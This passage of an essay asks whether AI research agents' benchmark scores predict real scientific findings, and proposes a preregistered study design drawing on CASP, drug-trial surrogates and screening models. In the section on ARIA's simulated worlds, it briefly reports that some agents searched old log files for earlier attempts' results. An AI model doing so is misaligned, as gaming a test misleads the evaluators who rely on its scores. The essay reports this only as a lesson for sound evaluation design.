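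This reply is right about what is possible, because one verified success refutes the claim that such systems can never produce anything new and correct. But the success shows this only for the system together with the people working with it. State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* points out that humans chose AlphaEvolve's problem, wrote the program that evaluated its answers and decided that the result mattered.

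An announced discovery shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. Suppose one system produces a valid finding in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. The better system needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the worse one needs about 300. With ten times as many attempts, the worse system is about as likely to have a discovery to announce. If the two systems had very different test scores, a reader who saw one discovery from each would wrongly conclude that the scores don't predict research success.

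Another reply, also correct, is that one important finding can outweigh many failures. This is a good objection to any list that gives a new cancer treatment the same weight as a minor correlation. But the value of a rare success has to be weighed against its frequency, which the announcement doesn't include. Suppose that each attempt, including the laboratory work to check it, costs $10,000, and that one in 1,000 leads to a treatment worth $1 billion. The expected cost of a treatment would be $10 million, far less than it is worth. If only one in a million attempts succeeded, the expected cost would be $10 billion, ten times what the treatment is worth.

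Anthropic uses historical examples to argue for the value of rare successes. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at chosen places, launched the biotechnology industry. An enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring made modern DNA copying possible, and CRISPR began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. A researcher who ignored any of these would have missed a major discovery. But the examples leave out the odd sequences that biologists spent years and money studying without finding a use for them.

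## What study would link scores to scientific impact?

A study linking scores to scientific impact would give many agents the same unsolved problems, record every hypothesis they produced and have outsiders test a random sample. Nobody seems to have done this with scientific agents on a useful scale. Researchers in other fields have had to determine whether an early measurement can stand in for a result that arrives years later, and their successes and mistakes suggest how to design the study.

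### Blind tests of protein structure

The shape of a protein largely determines what it does, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. Every two years since 1994, CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested methods of predicting the shape from the protein's sequence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories that have worked out a structure but not yet released it inform the organisers, who publish only the sequence. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors grade them blind. The predictions can therefore be checked against a known structure that no program can have learned from published data.

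In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experiments, according to The Decoder. A public database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists use them widely (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). In this case, a high score on a blind test came before a large contribution to science.

AlphaFold is only one system, so its success can't show how closely scores correlate with usefulness in general. CASP also has an advantage over tests of agents, because it grades the output that biologists want. A biologist who needs a protein's structure can use a correct prediction directly, but an agent's answer to a BixBench question has no such use because the answer is already known.

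Even in this field, success on one kind of problem didn't fully carry over to the next. AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, but many proteins work in groups called complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the test complexes to high accuracy, although most teams built on newer versions of AlphaFold.

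The lesson for testing agents is to use problems whose answers nobody has published, and to report scores for each kind of problem separately. CASP shows that outside researchers will supply such problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 56 research groups from 15 countries contributed the 101 structures that the assessors used in 2024.

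### Markers that misled doctors

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they expect to reflect the eventual outcome. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared some of these drugs with a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed their irregular beats.

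The marker predicted which patients would die, but not what would happen when a drug changed it. Statisticians therefore check a surrogate by collecting many trials and comparing each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. The surrogate is useful if treatments that improve it more also improve the outcome more.

Test scores could fail in the same way, because a test, like the trivia quiz imagined earlier, might predict discoveries only until developers start training for it. The study should therefore include agents whose scores rose for different reasons, such as a better base model, a better scaffold or practice on the test. Without these differences, it can't show whether raising the score also raises the number of findings that hold up.

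### Screening models in drug discovery

Drug companies screen large numbers of molecules in cells and animals before they test a few in people. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though the tools improved greatly. Around the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

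*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that drug screens had become worse at predicting which molecules would work in people. It defines a screen's predictive validity as the correlation between a molecule's result in the screen and its result in a later, more definitive test. In its mathematical model, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can matter more than a tenfold change in the number of molecules screened.

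Suppose one molecule in 100 would succeed, and a company keeps only the one in 10,000 that scores best on its screen. With a correlation of 0.4, the model implies that about 21% of the molecules it keeps will succeed. Screening ten times as many and keeping only the best one in 100,000 raises this to 28%. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to about 35%.

Scannell and Bosley offer their explanation of rising costs as a hypothesis, and there are other possible causes. But the calculation applies directly to agents, because they can produce hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. A laboratory with 1,000 hypotheses and the money to test ten can't use throughput figures, such as the number of papers Kosmos reads in a run, to choose among them.

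Scannell and Bosley also show that adding a second screen can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the final outcome. Two test suites may likewise rank agents in the same order without either predicting discoveries.

Few people have measured predictive validity even in drug discovery, because nobody can give large numbers of untested molecules to patients. Molecules that fail a screen seldom go further, so researchers don't learn how many of them would have worked. A study of agents can avoid this problem by also testing hypotheses from low-scoring agents and hypotheses that the agents ranked low.

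### A study in six steps

1. The organisers recruit about 40 agents whose scores differ widely, and fix each one's base model, scaffold and settings. They score every agent themselves, in exactly the form that will do the research. Similar agents would be little use, and the four in *TruthInsightBench* scored within two points of one another. The organisers also record other possible predictors, such as the evidence-grounded accuracy that Zhang and Li propose.

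2. Outside scientists choose 20 open problems from several fields. Every agent gets the same data, tools, time and money for each. King recommends fixing the question, the available information, the system and the human contribution before anyone knows the result. If people help during a run, the organisers record what they did and how much it mattered. In King's example, replacing a bottle of reagent counts for much less than supplying the decisive idea.

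3. Each agent registers every hypothesis before anyone tests it, along with its ranking, its confidence and a result that would prove it wrong. Specialists who don't know where a hypothesis came from rate how new and useful it would be, and estimate the chance that it is true. Otherwise an agent could achieve an excellent success rate by proposing things that everyone already believes.

4. The organisers draw one hypothesis at random from each agent's list for each problem, and pay independent laboratories to test it. They rewrite the hypotheses in a standard form so that the laboratories can't recognise the source. They also include some claims already known to be true or false, to find out how often the laboratories make mistakes.

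5. Human specialists work on the same problems with the same data, and the laboratories test their hypotheses in the same way. Another group of specialists works with agents. King cites a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For some problems, the organisers should also test hypotheses from a simple program or a random draw.

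6. The organisers record the strongest check that each finding has passed, using the five levels set out earlier, and continue for at least five years. Support in independent data could arrive within weeks and a laboratory result within months, but use in practice may take a decade or more.

The human group matters because human findings often fail too. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75% to 90% of preclinical results in high-profile journals don't hold up in independent experiments. An agent with a 25% success rate might therefore compare well with human scientists. These estimates aren't a fair baseline, though, because published results have already held up in the original experiments, while the agents' hypotheses would be untested. A fair comparison needs people who start from the same point as the agents.

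### How many findings and how many agents

Suppose the organisers want to know whether one agent's hypotheses hold up more often than another's. The number of tested findings they need from each agent is about

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agents' true validation rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20% and 40%, the formula gives 82 findings per agent, and smaller differences require many more.

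| True validation rates | Tested findings needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

These figures assume the laboratories never make mistakes. If they miss 20% of true findings and confirm 5% of false ones, actual rates of 20% and 40% will appear as 20% and 35%. The organisers would then need 138 findings per agent instead of 82.

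Comparing two agents still wouldn't show whether scores predict findings. That requires a correlation across many agents, and ten are too few. If the study found a correlation of 0.6 between score and validation rate across ten agents, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so scores could predict validation rates very well or not at all. With 20 agents and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.82.

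For a fixed number of laboratory tests, testing a few findings from each of many agents is better than testing many findings from each of a few. Testing fewer findings per agent makes each agent's measured validation rate less accurate, which lowers the correlation the study would typically observe, but the extra agents more than make up for this. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.6 and true validation rates that average 30% across agents, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

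| Number of agents | Findings tested per agent | Total tests | Typical observed correlation | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 820 | 0.54 | 36% |
| 20 | 41 | 820 | 0.49 | 60% |
| 41 | 20 | 820 | 0.42 | 80% |

Finding 41 agents is feasible, since Vals AI has already run 30 models through BioMysteryBench. But many of them would share a developer, training data or even a base model. Three versions of one model provide less information than three unrelated models, so the real chance of success would be lower than 80%.

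A narrow spread of scores would also make a correlation harder to detect. If the organisers chose agents whose scores varied only a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.18, which would probably be too small to detect with 41 agents.

Another problem is that agents with very different scores might propose similar hypotheses. Their validation rates would then be similar too, and the organisers might need many more tests to find a difference. Bisht and colleagues found that different models converge on similar ideas and that using more models adds little variety. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of only 2.9 distinct ideas, and taking one from each of ten models raised this to 3.6. In biology the increase was from 2.6 to 3.1. The overlap could save some money, because one experiment could serve every agent that made the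 same claim. But Bisht and colleagues measured similarity in meaning, and two hypotheses with similar meanings may still need different experiments.

### Cost and model turnover

The laboratory work would probably cost far more than running the agents. At $300 per attempt, the limit Epoch AI set for its Erdős problems, 41 agents could attempt 20 problems each for about $250,000. Testing the 820 resulting findings would cost $8.2 million if an independent experiment cost $10,000 on average, or $41 million at $50,000. These experiment prices are assumptions, since reanalysing an existing dataset might cost almost nothing and an animal study could cost much more. The human groups and repeat experiments would add to the total.

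That is a lot for one academic group, but not for a national funding agency or the developers who would benefit from the answer. The organisers could also save money by repeating only some of the experiments. They would need to choose these at random from both the successes and the failures, because repeating only the successes would miss true findings that the first laboratory wrongly rejected.

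Model turnover is harder to deal with. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026, so any agent in the study would be out of date before the first laboratory results arrived. A result about one agent would then be of little use.

The relation between score and validation rate could outlast the agents in the study. If agents that score 60% have twice the validation rate of agents that score 30%, the same may be true of next year's agents. The organisers could check this by running the study in rounds, as CASP does. Before each round, they would publish the validation rates that the old relation predicts for the new agents, then compare these predictions with the laboratory results. If they also included a few open-weight models, which anyone can store and rerun unchanged, they could tell whether a change in the results came from the agents or the problems.

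CASP shows that such rounds can be quick. In 2026 its organisers released the sequences between late April and the end of July and scheduled the conference for December. Biology experiments would take longer, but a yearly round with a small set of tests seems feasible.

### What could come sooner

A study in mathematics could give part of the answer within weeks, because results can be checked quickly. FrontierMath Erdős is a small version of such a study, but four of the five models it tested solved nothing. A better version would test more models and include some easier unsolved problems, so that most models solved a few and none solved them all.

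Claims from data analysis could also be tested quickly. For example, the organisers could give the agents half of the records in a medical database of 100,000 patients, register the patterns the agents claim to find, and test a random sample of those claims in the other half. This would catch patterns that arose by chance, such as Kosmos's weaker gene associations. It wouldn't catch errors that affect the whole database, such as those from a faulty measuring device, so the organisers should test the claims in a separately collected dataset where one exists.

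King describes another shortcut, in which an agent must anticipate discoveries made after a certain date using only knowledge from before it. The results would be available immediately. But a model might have learned about those discoveries during training, and King warns that information about them could still leak indirectly even with a strict date limit.

*Scientist World* (2026) already comes close to the required design for research on computational methods. Each model tries to improve on a published paper's method, with the same computing budget, in ten test environments. The improvements are measured, not checked against answers written in advance. Agents beat the researchers' reproduction of the paper's method in 84% of attempts that started from that method, and in 74% of attempts in another mode meant to encourage new approaches.

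A better score on one task isn't necessarily a contribution to science, though. The ten environments are also among those that take the least computing power to run, out of the 1,000 available, and the largest improvements may need more.

*Scientist World* also reports that a language-model judge's ratings of the research agreed closely with the measured results (a correlation of 0.89), although the judge was not given the scores. But the judge could read about the results in the agent's record, and two of the five qualities it rated were how far the agent had improved the result and whether its idea had paid off, so the close agreement is unsurprising. A test of whether ratings predict success would require the judge to rate each plan before the agent carried it out.

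Each of these quick studies would apply only to its own field, just as success with single proteins didn't guarantee success with complexes.

### The registry of hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry where developers would have to enter each AI-generated hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Medical researchers already register clinical trials this way to avoid changing the question after they see the results. The agent's software could submit each hypothesis automatically, so registration would add little work and no developer would skip it by accident.

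A complete registry would record the number of attempts, which announcements of discoveries leave out. It could also improve the agents, which learn mostly from published successes. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues trained models to predict the results of chemical reactions. When they altered the training data to favour successes, as the published literature does, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

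Registering hypotheses wouldn't be enough, because an agent could register both that a protein raises the risk of a disease and that it lowers the risk, then claim a success either way. It could also register 10,000 hypotheses and let people notice the few that turned out to be true. The registry would need to record which hypotheses somebody tested, what they found and how highly the agent had ranked each one beforehand. It would also need to record the exact version of the agent so that researchers could match its record to its test score.

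Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting everyone to agree and comply would be hard. Drug companies in particular have good reason to hide promising ideas from competitors. A registry could keep entries secret for a few years and still prove when developers submitted them. But if only some developers took part, they would probably be the ones with good results. The registry could therefore support the study but couldn't replace the random sample.

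### Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, has built an agent called Albert to study how well models discover things. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) placed Albert in five simulated worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, which differ from Earth's. Albert runs experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours and then submits a theory.

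Newer models did much better than older ones, but their results varied between worlds. Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics with either model. A single average score would hide these differences, which might matter when choosing an agent for a particular field.

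Some of Rowstron and Chadha's methods would suit the larger study. They run every model in the same scaffold and keep the worlds secret so developers can't train on them. They also learned to isolate each run after some agents searched old log files for the results of earlier attempts.

Rowstron and Chadha's scoring would need to change. They run each model three times in each world and count only the best run. A model that solves a world in 30% of its runs would appear to solve it 66% of the time, while one that always fails would still score zero. They also take no points off for false rules, though each one could waste months of work in a real laboratory. A model that states three true rules and two false ones therefore scores the same as one that states only the three true ones, as they acknowledge.

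They also gave Albert a more practical task, mixing 40 ingredients to make the best material with as few experiments as possible. They ran each model 50 times in each setup and compared it with an optimisation program they had written for the task. Each measurement contained random errors, but the final score depended on the material's true quality, so an agent that trusted one lucky measurement would do badly, as it would in real research.

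When Albert could also write its own code, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 used about 159, but Gemini's materials were the best on average. Which model is better depends on the price of an experiment, so the larger study would need to report both the share of findings that pass and the number of validated findings per dollar.

Rowstron and Chadha say that their worlds are not real laboratories. A score from these worlds could predict discoveries well, but it can't show that discoveries followed.

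### Racing cars and card games

Another way to avoid known answers is to use fields where experts constantly produce new ideas. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* uses Formula 1 racing and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Before the 2026 racing season, models proposed design ideas for the new cars, and the researchers compared these with what the teams built. The best model, GPT-5.2, matched 10 of 40 real innovations, but it proposed 166 ideas to do so.

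In the card game, models built decks from a recently updated set of cards, and the researchers compared their decks with 19 from a professional tournament. The best AI deck included five of the seven new cards in the third-place deck. Across 108 AI decks, the cards the models chose most often also tended to be the ones professionals used most (a correlation of 0.74).

The main advantage of this approach is speed, because the answers appear within weeks. They also come from people with strong reasons to get them right, and no model can have seen them in training. Similar studies are possible wherever many scientific groups work on the same problem and publish at about the same time.

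But the method rewards agents for having the same ideas as experts. It would count an idea as a hit even if every team tried it and regretted it, and would miss a brilliant design that no team considered. Nobody built the other 156 or so of GPT-5.2's ideas, so we can't tell how many were bad and how many were merely different from the experts' ideas. For card games, researchers could fix this by playing the AI decks against the professional ones and counting wins, but in science someone would have to run the experiment.

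### Papers and citations

Counting the papers that result from each agent's work, or their citations, would be much cheaper, but both numbers can rise without any increase in what people know. In Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published more than others and, as Bisht and colleagues report, received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists and with the narrower range of topics mentioned earlier.

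Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra papers. Either way, anyone judging by the number of papers would have inferred a huge gain in knowledge, even though the range of questions scientists asked had shrunk slightly.

Paper counts are an even worse measure of scientific impact for agents than for people. An agent can write a finished manuscript in hours, so the count mostly depends on how many its owner pays for. In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents produced 135 papers, none of which passed all the checks.

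Citations are harder to produce at will because they come from other researchers, but they take years to accumulate and favour popular topics. Researchers can also cite a claim that nobody has tested. The HD3 review reports that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people. *Scientific productivity* argues that scientists compete to be first and to publish and be cited as much as possible, and get little reward for checking whether findings are valid. Training an agent to collect citations would create the same pressure.

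Citations could still help at the last level of confirmation, use in practice, if someone read the citing papers to see whether they relied on the finding. A drug company that builds a project on a claim risks a lot if the claim is wrong, unlike researchers who only mention it in a paper's introduction.

### Results that would settle the question

The organisers should publish their criteria before the first test, because otherwise they could look through the results and pick a test suite, field or level of confirmation that gave favourable ones. The main outcome could be the share of hypotheses that pass an independent laboratory experiment, counting only those that specialists had rated as new and useful.

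A positive correlation wouldn't be enough to show that scores predict findings. Newer agents tend to be better at everything, so scores might predict findings only because newer agents score higher. The score should therefore improve on a forecast based on release date and cost. It should also predict the validation rates of agents that weren't in the study when the organisers worked out the relation.

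The relation would also have to be large enough to matter. If the true correlation were 0.6 and validation rates varied as much as assumed earlier, about 38% of hypotheses from the top quarter of agents would hold up, compared with about 22% from the bottom quarter. A laboratory that could fund 50 experiments could expect 19 successes instead of 11, a large enough difference to justify checking scores before choosing an agent.

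| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Scores predict the validation rates of new agents better than release date and cost do | The score is a useful guide in the fields tested |
| The correlation disappears among agents of similar age and cost | The score adds little to knowing how new and expensive an agent is |
| Training on similar questions raises the score but not the validation rate | The score stops being a guide once developers train for it |
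| Scores predict support in independent data but not laboratory results | The score is a guide to data analysis only |
| The correlation is close to zero, with a narrow interval | The score doesn't predict findings in the fields tested |

A small study couldn't establish the result in the last row. If ten agents showed a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.63 to 0.63, which includes strong correlations in either direction. With 41 agents, it would run from −0.31 to 0.31. Random errors in the measured validation rates would weaken the observed correlation, so the true one could be as high as about 0.44. The larger study would therefore rule out a strong relation but not a modest one.
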